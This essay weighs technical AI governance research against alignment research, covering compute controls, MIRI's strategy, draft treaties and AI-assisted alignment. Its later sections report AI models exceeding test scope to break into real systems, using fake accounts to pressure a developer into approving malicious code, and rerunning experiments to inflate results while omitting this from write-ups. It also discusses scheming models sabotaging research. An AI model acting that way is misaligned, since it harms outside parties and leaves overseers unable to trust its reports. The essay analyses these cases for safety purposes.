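# Technical AI governance research as a substitute for alignment research when alignment is very hard

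## What this research is, and what it means for alignment to be very hard

A technically skilled researcher who fears that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe can try to make AI systems safe through alignment research, or help make limits on them enforceable through technical AI governance research. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Technical AI governance research is technical work on tools for setting, checking and enforcing rules on AI. The two fields compete for the same people, since both need machine-learning engineers, security specialists and mathematicians.

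The strongest reason for choosing governance research over alignment research is that alignment may be close to impossible in the time available. If so, another alignment researcher would change little, and only slowing or stopping AI would help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, has changed its strategy for roughly this reason. Whether the reasoning holds depends on what governance tools can do and on what people mean by "close to impossible", which varies.

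### The two kinds of research

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains the alignment problem with a chess analogy. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people overseeing a system more competent than any human expert would be in the same position. Some alignment researchers work on training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and researchers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer. Others work on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

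In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) define the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. This work can show where a rule is needed, help decision-makers judge how well rival rules would perform, or provide the means to enforce a rule and comply with it. They map the field as a grid of six capacities a regulator might want, including assessment, verification and security, against the things a regulator might apply them to: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and the use of finished systems. They distinguish this work from alignment because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems", though they grant that the fields overlap in places. For instance, a dependable test for dangerous behaviour is as useful to a regulator as to an alignment researcher.

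Most of the grid covers topics unrelated to limiting AI development, such as how to identify AI-generated content, outside auditors' access to models, and the environmental costs of AI. The tools that would support limits on development are mainly in the column for compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. Three strands of work are relevant to such limits.

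Compute accounting establishes how many AI chips exist, who holds them, and how their owners divide chip time among uses. Without these figures, nobody can set a sensible limit on compute or notice when a party has exceeded it.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report or restrict how the chip is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways of governing AI at the hardware level, from records that cloud companies already keep to ideas nobody has built.

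Treaty verification research is the study of how one party to an agreement can check another's compliance without learning its secrets. For example, a company might want to prove that it had used its chips only to serve an existing model to customers, without revealing the model or the customers' data.

Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools in their catalogue speculative and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also warn that chip features that let a regulator monitor the largest developers could let a government spy on people with legitimate uses for the same hardware.

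### Why compute is the usual point of control

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives what has become the standard argument for regulating compute. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that anyone who has it can copy and pass on. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one large data centre that draws a great deal of power, so it is hard to hide. Compute is also easy to count, and developers measure a training run by the number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, it uses.

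The remaining advantage is that very few firms make the chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026) that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of those, and large American cloud companies use around 70% of the resulting chips.

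The first of these figures looks too high. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provide a little over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and that Google's and Amazon's own designs provide much of the rest. Fist's figure for the cloud companies looks more accurate. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though this measures ownership rather than use and the data do not cover every owner.

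Manufacturing may be even more concentrated than Fist's number suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors and controls essentially all of the specialised packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of that packaging capacity in 2025. A regulator who dealt only with Nvidia would therefore miss a large share of the world's AI compute, much more than one who dealt with TSMC.

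Controlling compute has limits. Training produces a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it, so a limit on training is mostly useful before the model exists. After that, chips still matter for running the finished model (inference), but only at large scale. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less, and that a small specialised model can be dangerous without using much compute. The chip supply may also not stay concentrated. In the same interview as Fist, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said that many chips are probably already in places where nobody tracks them, and that China is trying to build its own supply. Ansari thinks the period in which a handful of manufacturers could introduce such controls is already closing, and that the controls a treaty would most need are the least developed.

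### How hard alignment might be

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a view about it is best stated as a probability distribution over the possibilities, from easy to near-impossible. One researcher might put 30% on easy, 50% on middling and 20% on near-impossible. A colleague who accepts all the same experimental results might swap the first and last figures, and choose a different career as a result.

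Anthropic divides the range of difficulty into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as human feedback are largely sufficient, and the main dangers come from misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than themselves or dictate its values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic adds a "near-pessimistic" variant, in which the right response might be to halt AI progress and put the collective effort into safety research in the meantime.

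Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) offers a finer scale. Each level names the work that would be enough to align AI capable of transforming society. Level 1 needs hardly any, because systems interpret instructions in the commonsense way. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and feedback from other AI systems must supplement it at level 3. From level 4 upwards, good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, because a capable system may have learned to show its overseers what they want to see. Levels 4 to 6 call for scalable oversight, then oversight with AI systems doing part of the research, then interpretability. By level 7, researchers must run experiments on systems that could cause a catastrophe if they escaped. At level 8, abilities emerge so suddenly that even those experiments are useless or too dangerous, and only theory worked out beforehand will be enough.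 Level 9 requires replacing deep learning, the method behind all current leading models, with something fundamentally new. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle.

Martin suspects there are big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, and in 2023 placed the techniques then used on leading models between levels 2 and 3. Martin acknowledges that the ordering is one person's judgement. It is useful because it turns "alignment is hard" into a claim about which methods will fail.

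Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher whose scale was Martin's starting point, used the steam engine, the Apollo programme, and P versus NP (a famous problem in theoretical computer science) to illustrate how hard alignment might be. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, later used the same examples in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger thought it still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, and was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though it might come close.

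A "hard world" here means a possible situation where aligning very capable AI is close to impossible *in the time available*. The definition mentions time because a problem's difficulty matters only relative to the time and effort people put into it. A problem the size of the Apollo program can be solved with a decade and an enormous budget, but is practically impossible with two years and a modest one. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even that level of difficulty would probably end in disaster unless governments and developers take the risk more seriously. On that view, hard worlds cover much more than the upper end of the difficulty scale.

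### What "near-impossible" can mean

Alignment might be unsolvable in principle, as at Martin's level 10 and in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. A limit on AI would then have to be a halt, meaning a stop to the growth of AI capabilities that lasts for years or indefinitely, and in this case it would have to be permanent. Such a halt would be hard to enforce. As algorithms and chips improve, a covert project (AI development hidden from the parties meant to monitor it) needs less and less compute to reach a given capability, so the limit would have to grow stricter over time to keep its effect. Alignment research would still have a purpose. Anthropic describes its own role in this scenario as gathering evidence that safety techniques cannot work and sounding the alarm.

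Alternatively, alignment might be solvable, but not soon enough. The length of the limit would then depend on the speed of alignment research. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs thirty more years at the present rate of work and dangerous systems are five years away. The limit would have to last twenty-five years. If the field doubled its rate of work, alignment would take fifteen years and the limit would need to last only ten. If the shortfall is small, pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities, could be enough without a halt.

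The last possibility is that someone finds a solution and nobody can tell. A developer might have a working method and be unable to distinguish it from one that merely teaches a system to look safe. Hubinger traces this to the lack of ground truth when people oversee a system smarter than they are, because its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. In late 2025 Hubinger judged that people could still check models by reading what they had done. The misaligned behaviour seen up to then had, in Hubinger's view, been easy to recognise, which is also why it offered little reassurance about later systems. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, lists the growing difficulty of verifying alignment among the changes towards the scale's upper levels.

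In this case, a limit has to last until someone builds a test that all parties trust, and better training methods do not make that happen sooner. Such a limit would also be the hardest to sustain politically. Anthropic observes that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so the parties would be making sacrifices to restrict systems that appeared to behave well.

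Negotiators could not know in advance which of these limits they were signing, because twenty years of failed research would look much the same whether the problem was impossible or only slow to solve. A treaty with a fixed end date works only if alignment researchers just need more time and somebody guesses the date correctly. A treaty that ends when a condition is met, such as passing an agreed test, would work better across all the cases, but it depends on alignment researchers producing the test.

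### Marginal value

A researcher choosing between the fields needs to compare their marginal value, which is the good that one more researcher or one more year of work would do, given what others already do. If ten engineers would finish an inspection tool in twelve months and an eleventh engineer would cut that to eleven months, the eleventh engineer's marginal value is having the tool one month earlier, however important the tool is.

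A vital field can therefore offer a newcomer little, either because many people already work in it or because nobody's work makes progress on the problem. Martin reports that Olah's rule of thumb under uncertainty is to support any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning work that would otherwise go undone and that lowers the risk in at least some scenarios. Anthropic expects safety research to have its greatest effect in intermediate scenarios and to make little difference to the risk in pessimistic ones. A researcher who thinks alignment is probably near-impossible therefore has a reason to work on something else. But work on limits also has a weakness, because even the best inspection tool has no effect until governments or companies agree to a limit and use the tool.

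## The case for moving researchers to this work

The case for moving researchers from alignment to technical AI governance has five premises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues for the first two. The other three come from *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for engineers by Naci Cankaya, a researcher who works on treaty verification.

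1. Alignment is very unlikely to be solved in time. MIRI writes that the problem "is not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build AI smarter than people.
2. An enforced limit on AI development could still prevent a catastrophe. In MIRI's words, human survival "depends on delaying the creation" of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything that matters strategically.
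3. Enforcing a limit takes tools that do not exist. Cankaya wants outsiders to be able to "detect dishonesty about AI development and use" without seeing anyone's secrets.
4. Few people are building those tools. Cankaya calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding".
5. People with technical training can build them. Cankaya thinks that "a single person with the right skills can move the needle".

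The case depends mostly on the claim that an enforced limit could still prevent a catastrophe. If alignment and limits are both hopeless, a researcher who switches has only moved from one futile job to another, however few people were doing the new one. Governments would have to adopt a limit, and it would have to keep working despite cheating, better algorithms and countries that refuse to sign, and pessimism about alignment is not evidence that any of this will happen.

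### The forum debate of 2021 and 2022

The argument took shape on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that the situation looked extremely grim and that hard work alone would not be a way out. The author of *What would we do if alignment were futile?* (2021) assumed for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky was right, and asked what to do next. (The author has since disowned the post.)

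One possibility was to spend far more on alignment. The author guessed that the world spent $100 million a year on it and that progress grows with the square root of spending. Spending twenty times as much would then multiply the rate of progress by √20, or about 4.5, so the field would do about 22 years' work in five years. The author did not want to rely on money alone and also proposed ways to delay advanced AI, such as persuading OpenAI and other leading researchers, tightening American export controls, rousing public opinion, and treating violations of AI research norms as the United States treats nuclear proliferation. These delaying measures were all work for advocates and officials, and none involved anything for engineers to build.

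Commenters doubted both halves of the plan. One pointed out that unsolved problems tend to look impossible until somebody solves them, and that people had spent far more effort studying asphalt than alignment. Another thought governments would act only after a visible disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. A third expected restrictions on hardware to backfire by pushing developers towards more efficient methods.

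*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a post from April 2022, criticised MIRI directly. It described a hypothetical person who is more than 99% sure that their own approach will fail but still advises everyone to keep at it and ignore the alternatives. It argued that there must be some chance of success below which the alternatives deserve a look, and that MIRI should be discussing where that threshold lies.

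Some readers replied that MIRI had looked at the alternatives and found them just as hopeless. The world had not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and that ought to be easier than banning advanced AI. One commenter answered with an early version of the neglectedness argument. Even if banning AI research were half as hard as solving alignment, and banning gain-of-function research were a tenth as hard as banning AI research, the commenter doubted that the community would already have won the easier ban, because hardly anyone there had tried. On this view, the lack of a ban showed little about how hard such bans are.

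### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. According to its own history, Yudkowsky soon came to see aligning such a system as a serious problem, and the institute had moved most of its research to that problem by 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy programme. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this programme had largely failed.

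In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's leaders made the change because they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously during 2023 than the leaders had expected. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked worse. Elsewhere, MIRI's research leadership has put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term.

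One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research and that it should turn towards technical work that helps regulators, such as safety standards. MIRI soon did part of this, setting up a Technical Governance Team in 2024. MIRI's communications strategy (2024) ranked technical governance research alongside policy and communications, and above alignment research. That year, a member of MIRI's communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By December 2025, MIRI described this as a small amount.

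MIRI's example supports leaving alignment research more clearly than it supports joining technical governance research, because the institute invests most heavily in persuasion. For 2026 it projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which included most of the governance work. That year its governance team published studies of how to catch covert training runs during a pause and how to monitor chips without exposing private data. Much of MIRI's other output that autumn was for policymakers and the public, including a memo on China's willingness to negotiate and a news channel about AI.

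### The off switch, the draft agreement and Plan S

The governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. MIRI rates the dangers of each in its summary of the agenda. In the table, "lock-in" means that a bad outcome, such as authoritarian rule, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
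|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

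An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development on demand. According to MIRI's 2024 briefing on extinction risk, governments would need to identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites. They would also need to agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how everyone would carry it out. MIRI argues that even people who are relaxed about alignment should want this machinery, since it would also help against terrorism and international instability. A halt would last until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to continue, which MIRI thinks might take decades.

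The ratings are the team's own judgement of how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about, not of how likely it is. MIRI's summary lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, and a researcher deciding where to work needs to estimate that difficulty as much as the danger.

It also calls the halt "not a complete strategy", because something has to happen in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Some supporters of MIRI's change of course replied that serious enhancement is many decades away. If they are right, and ordinary researchers cannot solve alignment, the halt would have to last for generations.

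The team's draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would limit the number of FLOPs used in a training run. According to the version in a 2026 conference volume, it would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second ban might cover a method for splitting a large training run among many small, scattered sites, since this would help a covert project hide. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans, and acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

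The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues complicates the case for switching. They believe it would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force today, and that governments lack the political will to do so. If they are right, enforcement does not strictly need tools that nobody has built. Governments could begin with cruder methods, such as moving chips into a few guarded sites and inspecting them.

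New tools could still matter, for more modest reasons. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective, so methods that are good enough now may not stay that way. A government that would refuse crude inspection as too intrusive might also accept the kind Cankaya wants, which would protect its secrets. In this weaker form, the premise is that better tools would make a limit easier for governments to accept and harder to evade. Poor tools can also reduce support for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that until the company Hugging Face was hacked, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the tools for doing it were "not good".

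The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, named a full halt to AI development "Plan S", for "Shut It All Down". Its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) instead recommends a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the group sympathises with Plan S but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international deal would collapse or lose much of its force within five years. If a deal failed three years into a halt, researchers would have gained time but no better AI systems to help them. Lifland would therefore keep improving AI during the deal for as long as this looked safe.

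Soares prefers Plan S, expecting that people who rely on AI systems to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Other supporters like its simplicity, because banning the training of new models until there is a strong consensus that it is safe is easier for regulators than spending years making fine judgements about which systems are safe enough. Anyone who thinks alignment is close to impossible has good reason to agree with Soares, since AI assistance is worth little if nobody can tell whether its answers are right. But Lifland's worry about collapse still applies to them, and more strongly the longer their halt has to last.

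### What one more engineer would add

The main reason to expect a newcomer to achieve more in governance research than in alignment is that fewer people work on governance. Under the square-root rule from the 2021 post, applied to people instead of money, a newcomer to a field of 25 adds about ten times as much progress as a newcomer to a field of 2,500. These figures are illustrative and assume that both fields turn effort into progress at the same rate. They also don't show whether a given amount of progress on monitoring chips reduces the danger as much as the same amount of progress on alignment.

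The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, initiated a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed how to check compliance with an AI treaty. Cankaya, who reported on the workshop, treats it as only a beginning. Cankaya says verification had been an "orphaned problem" that influential people had noticed, but they had not met to agree on the next steps or who would take them. MIRI's governance team likewise says its agenda contains far more work than it can do alone.

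There is a practical reason to believe that one person can matter here, even though it is the kind of claim recruiters make. The workshop's participants thought engineers could learn a good deal about the equipment a treaty would need by building small demonstrations from ordinary parts. A project on that scale can depend on one person who knows how to build network hardware. That person would speed up the tool's development, but the participants did not agree on how far a finished tool would change political leaders' minds.

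It is less clear that alignment researchers are the people the field lacks. Cankaya lists ten kinds of engineer and scientist, most of whom work on hardware, networks or security. They include specialists in reprogrammable chips, data-centre networking, optical components, analogue circuits and the machines that financial firms use for high-speed trading. The list also includes machine-learning systems engineers and researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Some alignment researchers have those skills. But someone who has spent five years on interpretability might need a year or more of retraining to be useful, and a chip designer with no interest in AI safety might be the better recruit.

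A small field can also struggle to absorb new people. If money is as scarce as talent, adding a researcher who needs a salary does not relieve the shortage. MIRI ran a governance fellowship in the summer of 2026, partly to expand its team, but its later guide, *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* (2026), says it has no plans to run another soon. MIRI has also found that promising applicants have usually spent a lot of time studying the field before they apply. For some people, the alternative to an alignment job is therefore several months of unpaid reading. The neglectedness argument applies best to experienced engineers with savings or a grant.

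### Whether the argument needs certainty

MIRI's case for moving researchers depends on where they would most raise the chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it can hold even if MIRI's forecasts for alignment are too bleak. Suppose that alignment has a 30% chance of success, which a hundred more researchers would raise to 30.1%, and that an effective limit on AI development has a 5% chance, which the same hundred could raise to 6%. If either success would prevent a catastrophe, the hundred should work on limits, although alignment is six times as likely to succeed. If alignment instead had only a 2% chance and they could double it, they should stay in alignment, even though it would probably still fail.

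So the first premise can be much weaker. It only has to be that additional work on alignment yields little progress, and a person can believe this while thinking MIRI's 90% is far too high. MIRI thinks additional work yields little because most of the field works on topics outside the core of the problem or assumes the core away. But that is also a reason to move alignment researchers onto the core. It supports leaving the field only if nobody knows how to make progress on the core either, as MIRI's own record since 2017 might suggest. Some people add that alignment research speeds up AI development by making models more useful, which would lower its value further.

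### Whether governance only looks easier

Yudkowsky once sharply criticised the move to governance work. In a 2022 comment on LessWrong, he complained that because nobody knew how to make progress on the technical problem, people were drifting towards problems that looked less unsolvable, such as writing AI governance papers that politicians would ignore. He saw proposals to win over the major governments as ignorant of politics or as moral posturing. He accepted that governance work might leave the world better placed to use a technical breakthrough, but thought it could not succeed without one.

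One of the people whose work Yudkowsky was criticising replied that AI would probably advance gradually. The world would become very strange before the most dangerous systems arrived, and politics would change with it, so it was a mistake to judge what governments might do by what they were doing in 2022. The public response to AI the following year fits this reply better than it fits Yudkowsky's comment. By 2023 Yudkowsky himself was calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and MIRI soon made an international halt its main aim.

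His change of mind does not fully answer the complaint. MIRI was surprised in 2023 that people listened, but that falls far short of governments signing and enforcing a treaty. Engineers also like problems they can finish. A team can build a device that monitors a data centre's network, test it and publish the results, and this would be real progress on monitoring even if no government ever installed one. According to MIRI, alignment research has the same weakness when people publish steadily on questions they can answer and avoid the central one.

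MIRI responds that it never called governance easy, only less hopeless than the alternatives. That rebuts the charge of wishful thinking, but the decision then depends on comparing two very small chances, and a modest error in either could reverse the result. One reader of the January 2024 update thought MIRI had the comparison backwards, and predicted that it would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

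## The case for staying with alignment research

An alignment researcher can share much of MIRI's pessimism and still have good reasons to stay in the field. Alignment may be only moderately hard. If it is harder than that, alignment research may still produce the evidence that persuades governments to set limits on AI. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would multiply the value of today's groundwork. And people tend to do their best work in a field they already know.

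### Alignment may be only moderately hard

Nobody has shown that alignment is close to impossible. A researcher who is unsure how hard it is should expect alignment work to do most of its good in worlds where alignment is moderately hard, which correspond to Anthropic's intermediate scenario. Suppose that a hundred more alignment researchers would lower the risk by one percentage point in those worlds and make no difference in any other. Someone who gives those worlds a 50% chance should expect the hundred to lower the risk by half a point, and a pessimist who gives them a 10% chance should expect a tenth of a point. The pessimist should want the hundred to switch to governance only if they would lower the risk by more than a tenth of a point there.

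Someone can be very worried about AI and still think alignment is only moderately hard. A top Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Someone who believes that may also believe that alignment will probably succeed and that more research would improve the odds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces people's opinions of the company to how hard they think alignment is. Those who think the problems are difficult but solvable with Anthropic's methods view it very favorably, while those who think the problems are much harder see a grim outlook for every company.

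Alignment research is also useful if governments never agree on a limit. Companies would then build the dangerous systems, and the outcome would depend on whatever safety methods were ready.

But a limit would also help if alignment is only moderately hard, because it would give researchers more time. Uncertainty about the difficulty therefore raises the value of both kinds of work, and refutes only the claim that alignment research is worthless. Most alignment researchers already work on methods suited to moderate difficulty, so a newcomer can add less there. Still, a new training method can protect people as soon as one company adopts it, even if no agreement has been reached.

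### Alignment research produces evidence for limits

Governments are unlikely to restrict a profitable technology unless they believe it is dangerous, and alignment researchers supply some of the best evidence that it is. Anthropic says its role in a pessimistic scenario would be to show that safety methods fail and to raise the alarm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that even if nobody can align superintelligence, alignment research can help to show this, and so help to motivate restraint.

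An incident in 2026 gave this argument some support. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

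Anthropic found further cases in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three occasions when Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders could not have done this work without access to the transcripts.

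But the company that holds the evidence also has an interest in how people read it. Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. In its September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

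Outside investigators can correct a company's account, but only if they can see the evidence and publish it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually wide access to Anthropic's internal data when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

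Experts can also disagree about what a result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested. This disagreement leaves legislators without a clear answer about whether the problem is shrinking.

Not all alignment research produces evidence of danger, either. Better training leaves fewer alarming incidents to show a government, whether it removes a model's faults or only hides them. The argument therefore supports testing models, investigating incidents and building demonstrations of misbehaviour much more than it supports developing better training methods.

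Accidents may also persuade people more than experiments do. Mowshowitz stopped opposing forcing companies to slow down after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident no researcher had staged. But people still needed investigators to find out what had happened. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), the public learned only in August, after an investigation by METR, that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

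### AI systems may soon do the research themselves

If AI systems can do alignment research, the field's future output may depend very little on how many people work in it today. Carlsmith argues that we should ask how hard it would be to build AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, and then to solve the rest with its help. He calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He and others used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, which he now considers the wrong question.

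He reasons that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. If people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also solve it with help from such a system. The reverse does not hold, so a problem that human researchers could not solve alone might be solvable with AI assistance. This challenges the case for switching to governance research, because slow progress by people would no longer show that alignment is very hard. It also answers part of the complaint that current methods would fail on an arbitrarily powerful system. Those methods might only have to work on systems slightly more capable than people, which could then help to find better methods.

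Some alignment work done now would become much more valuable if AI systems took over much of the research. Suppose that AI systems will one day do 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work in a single year, but that people can trust only 10% of it. If a team of ten spends a year on better ways of checking such work and raises the share to 11%, it adds a hundred researcher-years of usable research, ten times what it put in. By the same reasoning, results that AI systems could soon produce unaided are worth less, so the case for staying is stronger for people who study how to check AI research or how to catch a system that is deceiving its overseers.

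Carlsmith devotes most of the essay to how the plan could fail. An alignment MVP might not be enough even in principle, in which case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers first. Even if the MVP could be enough, it might arrive with too little time left, or a company might give it too little computing power and staff.

People might also fail to get good work out of AI systems that are capable of it. A scheming system, meaning one that secretly pursues power, could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. A system that is not scheming could still do poor work because alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from, or because nobody did the tedious work of setting the system up properly. Overseers might also be unable to judge what a system produces. It might cheat on whatever measure they use, or give them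 research they do not know how to interpret.

The judging problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Tasks with a score to maximise are the easiest to check. Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is more worrying, because often people can check an argument only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. He hopes that AI systems could first automate the experimental research on a large scale, and that the results would help people judge the conceptual work.

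Recent tests suggest that this is still some way off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether AI can invent a useful training method. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They compared the results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

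On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. The researchers put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full report of the same name by Owen (2026), and the summary calls its technique a failure. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper and still could not fully match the human technique.

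The write-ups are more troubling for alignment than the scores. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Carlsmith warns about this kind of cheating, which should be easiest to catch on a task with a numerical score, as here. The researchers did catch it, but they had to check every result by hand, and there are no numbers to check in an argument about how a superintelligence would behave.

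Other tests showed a similar pattern. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests on tasks closer to alignment research. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

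This evidence doesn't show that automation will fail, since Epoch AI tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The danger is that AI will speed up the building of more powerful systems before it can do much for alignment. That may already be happening. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

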